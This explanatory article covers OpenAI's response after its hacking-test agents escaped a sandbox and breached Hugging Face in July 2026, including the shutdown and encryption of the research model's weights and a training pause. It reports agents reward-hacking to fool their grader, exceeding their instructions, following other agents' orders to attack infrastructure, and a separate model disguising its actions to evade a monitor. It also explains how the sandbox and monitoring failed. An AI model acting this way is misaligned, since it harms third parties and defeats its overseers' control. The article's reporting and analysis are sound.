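# OpenAI's deactivation of a research model after the July 2026 Hugging Face breach

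## The breach of Hugging Face and the two OpenAI models behind it

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI then shut down the unreleased research model mainly responsible. In Washington that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the model as "permanently deactivated". On 30 July the business magazine Fortune asked whether OpenAI had also quietly paused some of its AI development, and the company gave a partial answer in August.

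The research model has no public name. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August alongside a longer technical report, calls it Internal Model 1, or IM1. The other model in the breach, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available to OpenAI's customers. OpenAI ran both as agents, which are running copies of a model that can use tools and take many steps on their own. One model can run as thousands of agents at once.

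A trained model consists of a very large set of stored numbers, called its weights, and anyone who has the weights can run the model again. Developers save the weights at many points during training, and each saved version is called a checkpoint. Running a trained model is called inference. IM1 was trained with reinforcement learning, in which software scores a model's attempts at a task and the training process strengthens the behaviour that led to high scores.

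OpenAI trained IM1 for persistence and working with other agents, among other skills, and only a small number of its staff used the model. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), uses OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference to date the start of the model's training to 11 June, about four weeks before the breach.

### The test and its missing safeguards

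The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Academics at four institutions designed it, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave feedback, access to their models and help with some experiments. Each task starts from a real flaw in software such as the Linux kernel or the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. The agent receives the program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and has to turn these into a working attack.

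The agent must obtain a "flag", a secret string it can reach only by running code it has no permission to run. For a pass, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) also requires a second AI system to judge, from the record of the attempt, that the agent used the intended flaw and not an unrelated shortcut. In the paper's own experiments, with two hours per task, the best model (Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview) solved 157 of the 898 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120.

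When customers use OpenAI's models, programs called classifiers detect and block dangerous hacking requests. A test of hacking ability would mostly measure the classifiers if they were running, so OpenAI left them off and used versions of the models that refused less often. Wang and colleagues had disabled safeguards in their main experiments for the same reason.

Containment therefore depended on the sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to keep whatever runs inside it from affecting anything outside. OpenAI's sandbox had no direct internet connection, but it was linked to an internal package server, from which agents could install software, and that server could reach the internet. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, TIME's Harry Booth (2026) reports that Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks this link alone meant the environment was not truly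 sealed.

The lack of monitoring is harder to justify, because watching a test does not spoil its result. OpenAI already used automated monitors to check its models' written reasoning in many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but it did not use them on these tests. An anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that nobody monitored by default. OpenAI has since estimated that the monitoring system it had in late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate does not cover the system it had in early July.

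### From the restart to the admission

The tests that led to the breach were a restart of earlier tests. Agents had been leaving one another messages on the package server since May, when some got stuck on training tasks. On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator control of the server. OpenAI says in its technical report that a security tool raised an alert the next day. The staff on call traced the activity to ExploitGym, noticed the improvised message board, and advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

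On 4 July the server failed under the volume of agent activity. OpenAI took it offline, closed the routes it knew about and moved to a fresh copy, which erased the messages. According to the company, the leaders responsible for the response did not yet understand that agents had been cooperating through the server, or why that mattered. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

Much of the detail about the following week comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which investigated with the safety research group Redwood Research. According to the report, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on 7 and 8 July, all of which were supposed to work in isolation. On 8 July some of them reached the internet through the package server, using another flaw that neither OpenAI nor the server's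 maker knew about, and others started a new message board. Within three hours of the first message on what became the main board, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

On 9 July an agent took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud-computing company, and the agents used it as an outside base. Hugging Face counts the attack from that point. Its replay page, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, covers 9 to 13 July and opens with the attacker still confined to someone else's sandbox. OpenAI says Hugging Face's production systems, which run its live service, were compromised from 11 to 13 July. The dates are consistent because the earlier days were preparation.

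On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the message board. The next day, agents combined them with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software, first to read confidential data and then to run their own commands on the company's servers. As word spread on the board, agents dropped other projects and joined. METR estimates that about 700 agents took part in the attack, and more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already established on the board when it began were involved.

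In under 13 hours, the agents went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. According to OpenAI's final count, they ran code on 41 Hugging Face server processes, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories, along with production credentials and a limited amount of internal data.

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. METR suspects that an outside process killed them but could not establish the cause. The attack had mostly subsided by the time Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

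Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the entire intrusion to an autonomous agent system running on an unidentified model. The company had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company had found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. It had reported the breach to law enforcement. It guessed that the intruder had used either a commercial model tricked into ignoring its restrictions or an open model that never had any, and did not consider that the breach might have come from an AI developer's own test.

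OpenAI did not suspect itself either. On 17 July it wrote to Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Meanwhile, its agents were still running and were now attacking OpenAI's own research systems, and on 19 July they gained administrator control of a group of research machines. Some of that day's activity came from a third model, an internal relative of Astra, the model family OpenAI was then developing. OpenAI treats these events as separate from the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face breach, but they led to the agents' discovery. An alert on 19 July about unusual use of internal accounts started the investigation, and OpenAI began to stop the ExploitGym runs.

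The connection came to light almost by accident. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face so it could cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of the credentials because its attacker had used them. Its own investigation had also turned up the name of OpenAI's package server.

The next day, 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible, naming GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later it added that the second model, later named IM1, was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* noted that OpenAI had described a separate case on 20 July, in which it paused a different deployment after a model escaped its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing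 site GitHub.

### Why the agents went after Hugging Face

OpenAI initially said that the models had inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to ExploitGym and had gone to "extreme lengths" to get them. METR read the records of roughly 1,300 agents, with heavy help from AI, and came to the somewhat different view that most of the agents in the attack were looking for information about how the test was scored.

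The trouble began with test tasks that nobody could solve. Not every real flaw can be exploited, and test designers cannot easily tell in advance which ones can. Before the breach, OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Within hours the agents had found a shortcut that produced the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, so they expected a judge to review their records and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. They set out to learn how the judge worked so they could fool it, and hoped that data from other ExploitGym runs, stored on Hugging Face, would help.

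The agents were wrong about the judge. OpenAI had left that check out of its version of the test, so an agent that submitted its shortcut flag would have passed. OpenAI acknowledges that the effort did not improve the agents' scores.

AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. It is a familiar problem, and most cases are small, such as looking up an answer on a public website. This one led to an intrusion into another company because the agents had internet access and a lot of running time, and they helped one another.

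OpenAI maintains that no human directed any part of the breach, and the evidence METR gathered supports that. The agents had written instructions to use only the specified flaw, with a warning that any other approach would fail. The orders to attack Hugging Face came from other agents. A few coordinated the others, assigning work and telling them when to hold back, and agents frequently carried out such requests while noting in their reasoning that the work was outside their task. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Some agents declined, including one that reasoned, "This is wild, multi-agent coordination, clearly infrastructure hacking. We should not."

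### What each model did

METR attributes about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack to IM1, which it calls HPIM, and about 5 per cent to GPT-5.6 Sol. It could not exclude a small contribution from other models. IM1 agents found the exposed credentials, worked out how to get into Hugging Face's servers, took over the machines behind them and then reached the company's cloud accounts, private code and internal messaging platform. They also broke into the application on Modal.

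GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part, but its agents did more than use the message board. One repeated the central attack on a different Hugging Face server and obtained temporary credentials there, but failed to get further. Another copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one. A third used a credential from the message board to read ten protected rows of a model evaluation dataset. These agents ran without the classifiers that are applied when the public uses GPT-5.6 Sol.

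The 95-to-5 split shows each model's share of the agents that took part, but not how readily each model joined in. A model with more agents in the tests would supply more of the attackers even if its agents were no more inclined to attack, and OpenAI withheld some of the figures on how many agents it had launched.

Hugging Face was the only company whose platform the agents compromised, but they also got into accounts elsewhere. In its 28 July update, OpenAI listed four accounts on four other services, all of which the agents had entered with credentials that were already publicly exposed. They used one account to relay traffic and stage material, and another to store data. They only read the other two, neither of which helped with the attack on Hugging Face. By then, OpenAI had also found a few more accounts that its models had entered during other evaluations. In September, OpenAI still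 ranked the Hugging Face intrusion as the most severe activity of its kind that it had found, on its running page about such cases, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*.

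## What OpenAI did to the research model, step by step

In a post on 21 July, OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face and listed five measures: tighter controls on its research infrastructure, a joint investigation with Hugging Face, disclosure of the flaw to the software's maker, access to OpenAI's models for Hugging Face's defenders, and stronger protections for future training and tests. It did not mention shutting down any of the models until a week later, in one sentence of an update to the post. The technical report of 26 August gives dates for the individual steps, but they are not entirely consistent.

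### From stopping the test to stopping the model

OpenAI took action on the ExploitGym test before the model. According to the report, staff began stopping test runs at 17:37 UTC on 19 July, about five and a half hours after the alert that started the investigation. By the next day, they had blocked everyone at the company from launching the test. They also removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and temporarily cut off every research sandbox from outside networks.

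These steps did not disable IM1 itself. Stopping an agent leaves the model's weights unchanged, and anyone with permission to use them can start a new agent. After 20 July, OpenAI's researchers could no longer run IM1 on ExploitGym, but they could still have used it for other work.

By 23 July, OpenAI writes, staff had reported that all "workloads" involving IM1's family of models had shut down, and the company had "locked down" the weights. A workload is any computing job, such as a training run or a test. OpenAI does not define "locked down", but the phrase normally means removing people's and programs' permission to load the weights. On this chronology, confirmation that the model family was off came up to two days after OpenAI told the public that its models were responsible.

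On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and inference related to IM1. OpenAI does not explain what was left to stop if every workload had ended by 23 July. Perhaps individual teams had reported back on the jobs they knew of by 23 July, and a company-wide order followed on 25 July. The 25 July stop was also broader, because it covered "derivative models".

A derivative model is built from another model, either by training the older model's weights further or by training a new model to imitate the older one's output, which is called distillation. OpenAI does not say which kind it means or how many derivatives IM1 had. Including derivatives mattered because a model that starts from IM1's weights is likely to behave much like IM1. The 25 July step did not cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers continued to use.

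### The checkpoint that staff missed

On 29 July OpenAI shut down one more checkpoint, which it describes as "low-traffic" and "from the same model family". Traffic means requests to a running model, so the checkpoint was running on a server, and people or programs had probably been using it occasionally.

Such an oversight is easy to make because researchers copy interesting checkpoints to other storage and set them up for experiments, and a search for busy jobs can miss a server that handles few requests. To shut a model down completely, a company needs a list of every saved version and every place where one is running. OpenAI evidently did not have a complete list on 23 July.

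The day before, in its 28 July update, OpenAI had written of the research model: "Following the incident, we deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access." If the missed checkpoint was a version of IM1, OpenAI announced the deactivation before completing it, and the stop of 25 July had also been incomplete. If it was a sibling of IM1, the sentence may have been accurate, but the report that the whole family had shut down by 23 July was wrong. OpenAI's description fits both possibilities. The company updated its post again on 29 July to add information about its outside investigators, but did not mention the checkpoint.

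For about six days, people inside OpenAI believed that the model family was off when part of it was still running on one little-used server. The lapse was small by the standards of that month, and OpenAI disclosed it unprompted in August, but it affects how far to trust any claim that a shutdown is final.

### Altman's stronger word

The sentence about deactivation in OpenAI's 28 July update refers to only one model, though Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, thought it could mean that OpenAI had slowed or stopped research in the area. OpenAI also said in the update that no model "planned for upcoming release" had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. That wording was compatible with the involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released.

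Nolan (2026) wrote in *As the AI industry calls for help to “pace” AI development*, a Fortune newsletter of 30 July, that Altman had "upgraded" the company's statements while in Washington by saying the model had been "permanently deactivated". Nolan quotes only those two of Altman's words and does not give the day or the question that prompted them. The most likely day is Wednesday 29 July, when Altman spoke to reporters on Capitol Hill. But Nolan describes a week of questions between meetings, and the newsletter came out early on Thursday afternoon, so Altman could have said it on another day.

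Two other accounts of Altman's Capitol Hill remarks do not mention what happened to the research model. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him on the need to "pace" AI as models become more capable, and Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) covers his support for legislation. The evidence for the phrase is therefore a reporter's short quotation of a spoken remark, and it is hard to know how carefully Altman chose it. He may have meant that OpenAI would never run the model again, or only that it had no plans to.

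Altman was in Washington to preview Astra, OpenAI's next family of models, to senior officials. Semafor reported that he was due to meet Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and he also met senators. According to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit*, a digest of other outlets' reporting, he also planned to see White House chief of staff Susie Wiles.

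The government was then finishing a voluntary process for prerelease testing of advanced models, under an executive order President Trump had signed on 2 June. It sought access to new models for up to 30 days before release, and agencies had until 1 August to decide how the testing would work. When reporters asked when or whether OpenAI would release its new model, Altman replied, "Not sure. That's part of what we're here to talk about."

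So Altman was asking officials to consider a new model barely a week after OpenAI had admitted that an earlier one had attacked another company. An assurance that the earlier model was gone for good would have helped him, which is a reason to look for the word in OpenAI's written statements, since staff have time to check what those commit the company to. The word is not in the 28 July update, and OpenAI did not repeat it in either of its August accounts.

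### What happened to the weights

OpenAI's August technical report gives the most specific account of what happened to IM1. OpenAI writes that it isolated the checkpoints of IM1's family in restricted storage, removed "available copies" from the places where researchers had kept them, and began "rekeying" the checkpoints.

Restricted storage limits who can reach the files. With the scattered copies removed, a researcher who tries an old file path or a script that loads the model from one will find nothing there. These duplicates are the only copies of IM1's weights that OpenAI reports removing. The company kept the versions in restricted storage.

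Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with a secret key can read it, and rekeying replaces the key. Companies commonly either decrypt the file and encrypt it again with a new key, or leave the file alone and change a second key that protects the first. Both methods are meant to stop people who held the old key from opening the stored file. Rekeying does not protect a copy that someone made earlier and can still open with the old key.

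OpenAI had a particular reason to change keys that July. On 19 July, the agents attacking its own systems read 956 entries in a service that stores passwords and keys, including master keys for the package server and credentials for a security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not say whether any of these entries protected model weights, but security teams normally replace any key that an intruder could have seen.

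Rekeying also suggests that in July or August OpenAI expected to keep the files for at least a while, because files about to be deleted have little need for a new key. OpenAI could have wanted a single well-guarded key that it could later destroy, but it has announced no such plan.

In the shorter post accompanying the report, OpenAI sums up these steps as "quarantining IM1's weights". "Quarantining" is a good description because antivirus software quarantines a suspicious file by moving it somewhere it cannot run, and an administrator can release it later.

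Immediately after describing the stop on IM1 and its derivatives in the technical report, OpenAI writes that "re-enablement of models" depends on the workload and is subject to environment and network restrictions, monitoring and review. The sentence does not name IM1 and may refer only to the derivatives, or to other research models that OpenAI had halted during the response. But OpenAI placed it between two sentences about IM1 and did not exclude IM1, which it could easily have done if it had ruled out ever running the model again.

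### Why encrypted weights can come back

A toy example shows how encryption differs from deletion. Suppose a model has four single-digit weights and the secret key has four digits. Encrypting the model means adding each digit of the key to the corresponding weight and keeping only the last digit of the sum, so 3 plus 7 gives 0.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
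| Secret key | 7 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Encrypted file | 0 | 6 | 3 | 8 |

Someone who has only the encrypted file, 0638, cannot run the model. Each of the 10,000 possible sets of weights would produce 0638 under some key, so the file alone gives no clue to the right one. Someone who also has the key can subtract it and get back 3142, the exact original weights. The restored model will behave just as it did before, whether the file has been in storage for a day or ten years.

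If the company deleted every copy of both the original weights and the encrypted file, the key would still be 7596, but there would be nothing to subtract it from. The company could pay to train another model with the same data, tasks and code, and that model might behave similarly. But its weights would almost certainly differ, because large training runs involve a good deal of randomness.

Destroying the key has the same effect as deleting the file, if no other copy of the key exists and nobody has kept an unencrypted copy of the weights. Security engineers call this cryptographic erasure, and they use it because a key is easier to destroy thoroughly than a huge file with many backups. Keys are commonly 256 bits long, which fits into 64 typed characters, and can encrypt files of any size.

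OpenAI has reported encrypting IM1's weights, but it has not reported deleting all of them or destroying the key. While the files and a working key both exist, "permanently deactivated" is a promise by OpenAI not to run the model again. Its current leaders may fully intend to keep that promise, but later leaders could change their minds and have the model running again in little more than the time it takes to decrypt and load the files.

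A promise like this can still be useful, depending on how hard it is to break. OpenAI could make it harder to break without destroying anything. It could split the key into five parts and require any three to open the files, so that no single executive or engineer could restore the model, and it could give some of the parts to people outside the company. It could also publish the conditions under which it would use the key and commit to announcing any use.

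Deleting the weights in July might have caused OpenAI legal trouble, because Hugging Face had reported the breach to law enforcement and US companies that expect litigation generally have a duty to preserve relevant evidence. Keeping the weights would also let researchers test whether a new safeguard stops the same model that carried out the attack. OpenAI has not said whether it kept them for either purpose. Deletion would end the risk that someone steals or misuses the model, or that people under commercial pressure bring it back.

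### What OpenAI has not disclosed

The July and August statements do not specify who holds the keys, how many people do, or who could authorise a restart. OpenAI says it is drafting a protocol that will set out who may approve "restoration" after an incident involving misaligned models. An internal Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board review its response to the breach. OpenAI does not say whether either body would have to agree before anyone opened IM1's files, or what finding would justify opening them.

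It is also unclear whether anyone has run IM1 since the shutdown. After the incident, OpenAI built a new evaluation that measures how readily a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. OpenAI found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT. OpenAI had to run a model to get this result but does not name it. GPT-5.6 Sol would have been suitable, so the result is not evidence that OpenAI broke its promise. But if the model was IM1, either OpenAI ran the experiments in the few days before 25 July or "deactivated" allowed for exceptions. OpenAI also checked whether its automated reviewer would have flagged the agents' actions, but it could do this using existing records of the attack.

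A shutdown inside OpenAI would also be incomplete if a copy of the weights existed elsewhere. A Substack essay, *…but have the weights left the server?*, calls on OpenAI to show that the model did not copy itself to someone else's computer, though it concedes that this does not seem very likely. The technical report describes no theft of weights, and there are practical reasons to doubt one. The agents' actions ran in sandboxes that did not need to contain the model, whose weights are normally stored on separate servers. In OpenAI's account of the agents' transfers, the largest file with a stated size is a 731-megabyte dataset, while the weights of a leading model typically take up hundreds of gigabytes or more.

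Still, on 19 July agents had administrator control of a group of OpenAI's research machines, and OpenAI does not say in the report that it checked for copied weights and found none. Nolan records that when a reporter on Capitol Hill asked Altman that month whether OpenAI's models could have hacked other systems, he answered, "I mean, there could be, yeah." The question was about intrusions, not stolen weights, but his answer shows that OpenAI's search was unfinished when he called the model permanently deactivated.

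US Representative Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI on 10 August, and the company replied on 31 August. In a follow-up letter of 2 September, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and asked for full answers by 15 September. He listed nine matters that OpenAI had left unanswered, including what happened to the credentials and data that the models took. The list does not include what happened to the research model's weights.

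## Whether OpenAI had quietly paused development

OpenAI could shut down IM1 without slowing its other work, but in the 30 July newsletter Nolan asked, "Has OpenAI quietly hit pause on some AI development?" The question was based mainly on three remarks. Altman had said on a podcast, "We paused training." OpenAI had written on 28 July that it had deactivated the research model, and Altman had said in Washington that the deactivation was permanent.

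Only the podcast remark was about a pause. The other two concerned IM1 alone and were not evidence about the rest of OpenAI's work.

### "We paused training"

Altman made the remark on Invest Like the Best, Patrick O'Shaughnessy's interview show. The episode covers OpenAI's history and plans, with about three minutes on the Hugging Face breach. The show notes are undated, but Nolan, writing on Thursday 30 July, placed the interview "earlier this week", so the episode probably came out between Monday 27 and Wednesday 29 July. Altman could have recorded it days earlier, but not before 20 July, when OpenAI's investigators first connected its agents to Hugging Face.

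Explaining why the breach had shaken him, he called it the first security event he had felt viscerally and said that OpenAI had paused training. He added that the company had to secure its sandboxes against models able to chain several unknown flaws together. He then raised a wider slowdown, but only as a possibility, saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to adapt.

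OpenAI had many training runs going at once, so by "training" Altman could have meant all of them, the runs that used the compromised sandboxes, or IM1 alone. Park (2026), in *Altman Calls for Pacing AI Development*, took him to mean IM1 alone. Park's outlet, Forkast, calls its writers "minds" and appears to publish articles written by AI, so this is weak evidence of what Altman meant. Still, it was a reasonable guess, and OpenAI had stopped IM1's training on 25 July. Nobody outside the company could tell from the remark which models had stopped training, or whether they had started again.

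On 21 July, nine days before Nolan asked, OpenAI said in its first post about the breach that it was imposing strict controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity" while the flaws were being fixed. Nolan's newsletter did not mention this statement. OpenAI had not said that any training had stopped.

### What stopped, and for how long

OpenAI answered this question on 18 August in a blog post and a press briefing. The post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), describes several stoppages that began at different times and covered different work. A later post, *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), adds some dates and figures. The table combines information from both posts. The start date of the RL pause is an estimate, explained below.

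| Work | Stopped | Resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models in research clusters, where they could run code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the incident, about 20 July | A limited way to run code came back "fairly quickly"; other work returned case by case |
| The container service that OpenAI used for training | 20 July | Came back with heavy restrictions; no date given |
| RL on the latest models intended for deployment | Between 20 and 30 July | Two weeks later |
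| The largest planned frontier RL run | No date given | Still on hold on 26 August |
| Astra work that did not meet new security rules | From 7 August | A "significant number" of workloads still paused on 18 August |
| Smaller training runs and tests | Continued, some under new controls | |
| Customer products and other research | Continued | |

The container service explains why the stoppages fell mainly on RL. A container is a packaged environment for running software. When a model practises coding or hacking tasks during RL, its code runs in a container, and the training process uses the results to score the attempt. Most RL on such tasks cannot proceed without containers. Pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns by predicting text, does not need them, and neither post lists pretraining among the work that stopped.

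OpenAI does not date the two-week RL pause, but its September chart of RL compute shows that the pause came after the company shut down the container service on 20 July. If Altman was referring to this pause on the podcast, it had begun by 30 July and ended between 3 and 13 August, more likely toward the start of that range. On any of those dates, the pause was in force on the day Nolan's newsletter came out, so the answer to the question was yes.

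The interruption to Astra lasted longer than two weeks. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra and imposed restrictions that were still holding up much of the work on 18 August. If the RL pause ended on 3 August, there was a four-day gap before these restrictions began. If it ended after 7 August, there was no gap. Astra's development was therefore under some kind of unusual restriction for most or all of the 29 days from 20 July to 18 August.

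Astra's RL did not stop completely either. OpenAI said in its September post that most of the Astra-class RL experiments between 20 July and 6 August, measured by the share of computing hardware they used, were meant to test the new security and safety measures. OpenAI does not explain the rest. They may have run in the few days of that period outside the two-week pause, or on Astra-class models that OpenAI did not intend to deploy.

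OpenAI calls the largest run "planned", which suggests that the company postponed it before it started rather than interrupting it. In the meantime, OpenAI was doing smaller runs to see how models behaved and to test its safeguards before committing to the largest one. Postponing a run can be a bigger setback than interrupting one if the postponed run was meant to produce the next leading model, but OpenAI has not disclosed the run's size, its planned start date or the model it was for.

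Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported from the briefing that other research and work on customer products had continued. According to Forlini, OpenAI had never before paused parts of AI development over safety concerns.

### What the pause cost

OpenAI says that meeting the new standards took substantial engineering work and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it doesn't say how much it spent or how long the delays were. Experts told Fortune in early August that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the breach. That estimate excludes the cost of idle or redirected training hardware.

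The only burden that OpenAI quantifies is its continuing use of automated monitoring, which it now requires for all RL training and tests that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. From 7 August, the requirement also covered every use of Astra with tools. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (each word or piece of a word it produces). When a detector finds something suspicious, it passes the case to larger AI systems, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. If those systems find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

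OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the inference compute being monitored. If a set of tests uses 100 hours of chip time to run the model, the monitors use about 20 more. Pretraining and much other work fall outside the requirement, so the estimate does not apply to OpenAI's total computing. The added compute also varies widely between workloads.

A 20 per cent increase in the compute needed to run models slows research and, unlike a pause, has no end date. If OpenAI had a fixed stock of chips for a given kind of RL work and used them all to run models, it could now do about 83 per cent as much of that work as before (100 divided by 120). In practice the loss would be smaller, since part of the hardware in an RL run is used to update the weights.

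### Where the computing power went

Pausing one kind of training slows a company less if it can use its chips for other useful work. OpenAI's September post gives unusually direct evidence on this because it reports how the company divided its GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, before and after the 7 August restrictions.

In the week after that date, the hardware allocated to Astra-class models in the RL workloads that OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59.2 per cent. The allocation to all other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the drop. OpenAI does not publish the underlying numbers, but if 17.2 per cent of the other models' allocation equals about 85 per cent of what Astra lost, the other models must have started with about 2.9 times as much hardware as Astra. For every 100 GPUs in use before 7 August, the division would have been roughly as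 follows.

| | Before 7 August | The week after |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

So the August restrictions cut Astra's RL work by more than half but the total by only about 2 per cent. OpenAI draws the same conclusion and adds that researchers described finding other uses for chips they could no longer use on Astra. Researchers can later apply much of what they learn from weaker models, such as which training methods work, to the strongest model, although work on weaker models is not a perfect substitute for work on the strongest one.

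The July shutdown had a larger effect. OpenAI reports a "sharp decline" in RL training compute after 20 July, while teams rebuilt their work to fit the new environment, but gives no percentage. The table above uses early August as its baseline, when RL compute may still have been well below normal. The small change in the total in the second week of August is therefore compatible with a large loss in the last ten days of July.

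Other figures in the September post suggest that research in general continued. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, in data going back to January 2025. This measure excludes anyone who could not run experiments, and it counts a tiny experiment the same as a huge one. Still, a record month is hard to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI's researchers were mostly idle.

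### How quiet the pause was

OpenAI never kept the slowdown secret. It mentioned the setback to research in writing on 21 July, and its chief executive said on a popular podcast about a week later that training had paused. But OpenAI did not describe the two-week pause until 18 August, after it had ended, so nobody outside the company could have asked useful questions about its terms while it was happening.

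OpenAI had several opportunities to be clearer. According to Fortune (2026), its president, Greg Brockman, dodged questions about the breach at a round table with reporters on 23 July, saying the investigation was continuing. In a statement the next day, the company promised a technical report but gave no date for it. Its updates of 28 and 29 July did not mention the halt in training. OpenAI may have had security reasons to say little about which systems were offline, but a sentence giving the scope and start date of the pause would have revealed almost nothing to an attacker.

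OpenAI was much more open about Astra, and the public learned of that model's slowdown as it began. The company reached its conclusion about Astra's hacking ability on the evening of 6 August and published it the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The same day, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development and pause internal activities that did not meet the stricter security requirements.

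On 20 July, in a post about models that work on one task for a long time, OpenAI reported a separate case in which it had temporarily cut off its own staff's access to a model. That model had left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, and had also disguised its actions to get past a monitor.

In the 20 July case, OpenAI withdrew the model from use for a time, then published its own account of the episode as a lesson in improving safeguards. It announced IM1's withdrawal while the investigation was still going on, in terms that suggested the model would not return. The 20 July case is consistent with Forlini's point that the summer's pause was a first, because it interrupted the use of a trained model, not the training of new ones. But it does show that OpenAI had already treated a temporary stop as an ordinary response to a misbehaving model, and the more final language about IM1 departed from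 that practice.

On balance, "quietly" is a fair description of the RL pause between 20 July and 18 August, but not of the restrictions on Astra. The podcast remark made the pause public only in that an attentive listener could learn it existed.

### From the pause to the release of Astra

OpenAI restated its position on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold, and OpenAI wrote that some research workloads were "slowly resuming" while others needed further upgrades. It had also moved staff to security, safety and alignment work.

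By early September, OpenAI was close to releasing Astra, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, which reported from a meeting of G20 ministers in North Carolina. Altman confirmed that the Trump administration had reviewed the model under the voluntary process, and told Axios that OpenAI had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon". His remark suggests that OpenAI had not halted development for long, though he had reason to sound confident just before a launch.

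Astra models reached customers during the autumn. OpenAI withheld one version, GPT-6.1 Astra, but Willison (2026) was discussing the next, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller relative, GPT-6.2 Sol, were listed the next day on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies. GPT-6.2 Astra was in use a little over 14 weeks after the restrictions of 7 August.

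This sequence rules out a lasting halt to development of the Astra family. It cannot show how long the pause delayed the first release, because OpenAI had not announced a release date.

The fate of the largest run is still unknown. OpenAI said on 26 August that it was on hold, and does not appear to have announced since then that it has started or been cancelled. In its September post, the company said only that some workloads had resumed and others "remained paused". GPT-6.2 Astra could have come from that run, but it could equally have come from smaller runs while the largest was on hold.

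### Whether the pause shows in OpenAI's pretraining record

In November OpenAI released data that might indicate whether it had paused development. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Developers normally keep such figures private. Pachocki proposed using them to set common limits on how fast the industry develops AI. A serious slowdown in pretraining should eventually be visible in the figures.

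Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, with lower loss meaning better prediction. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the tester shows the model part of a text, looks up the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and takes the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of these values over many tokens.

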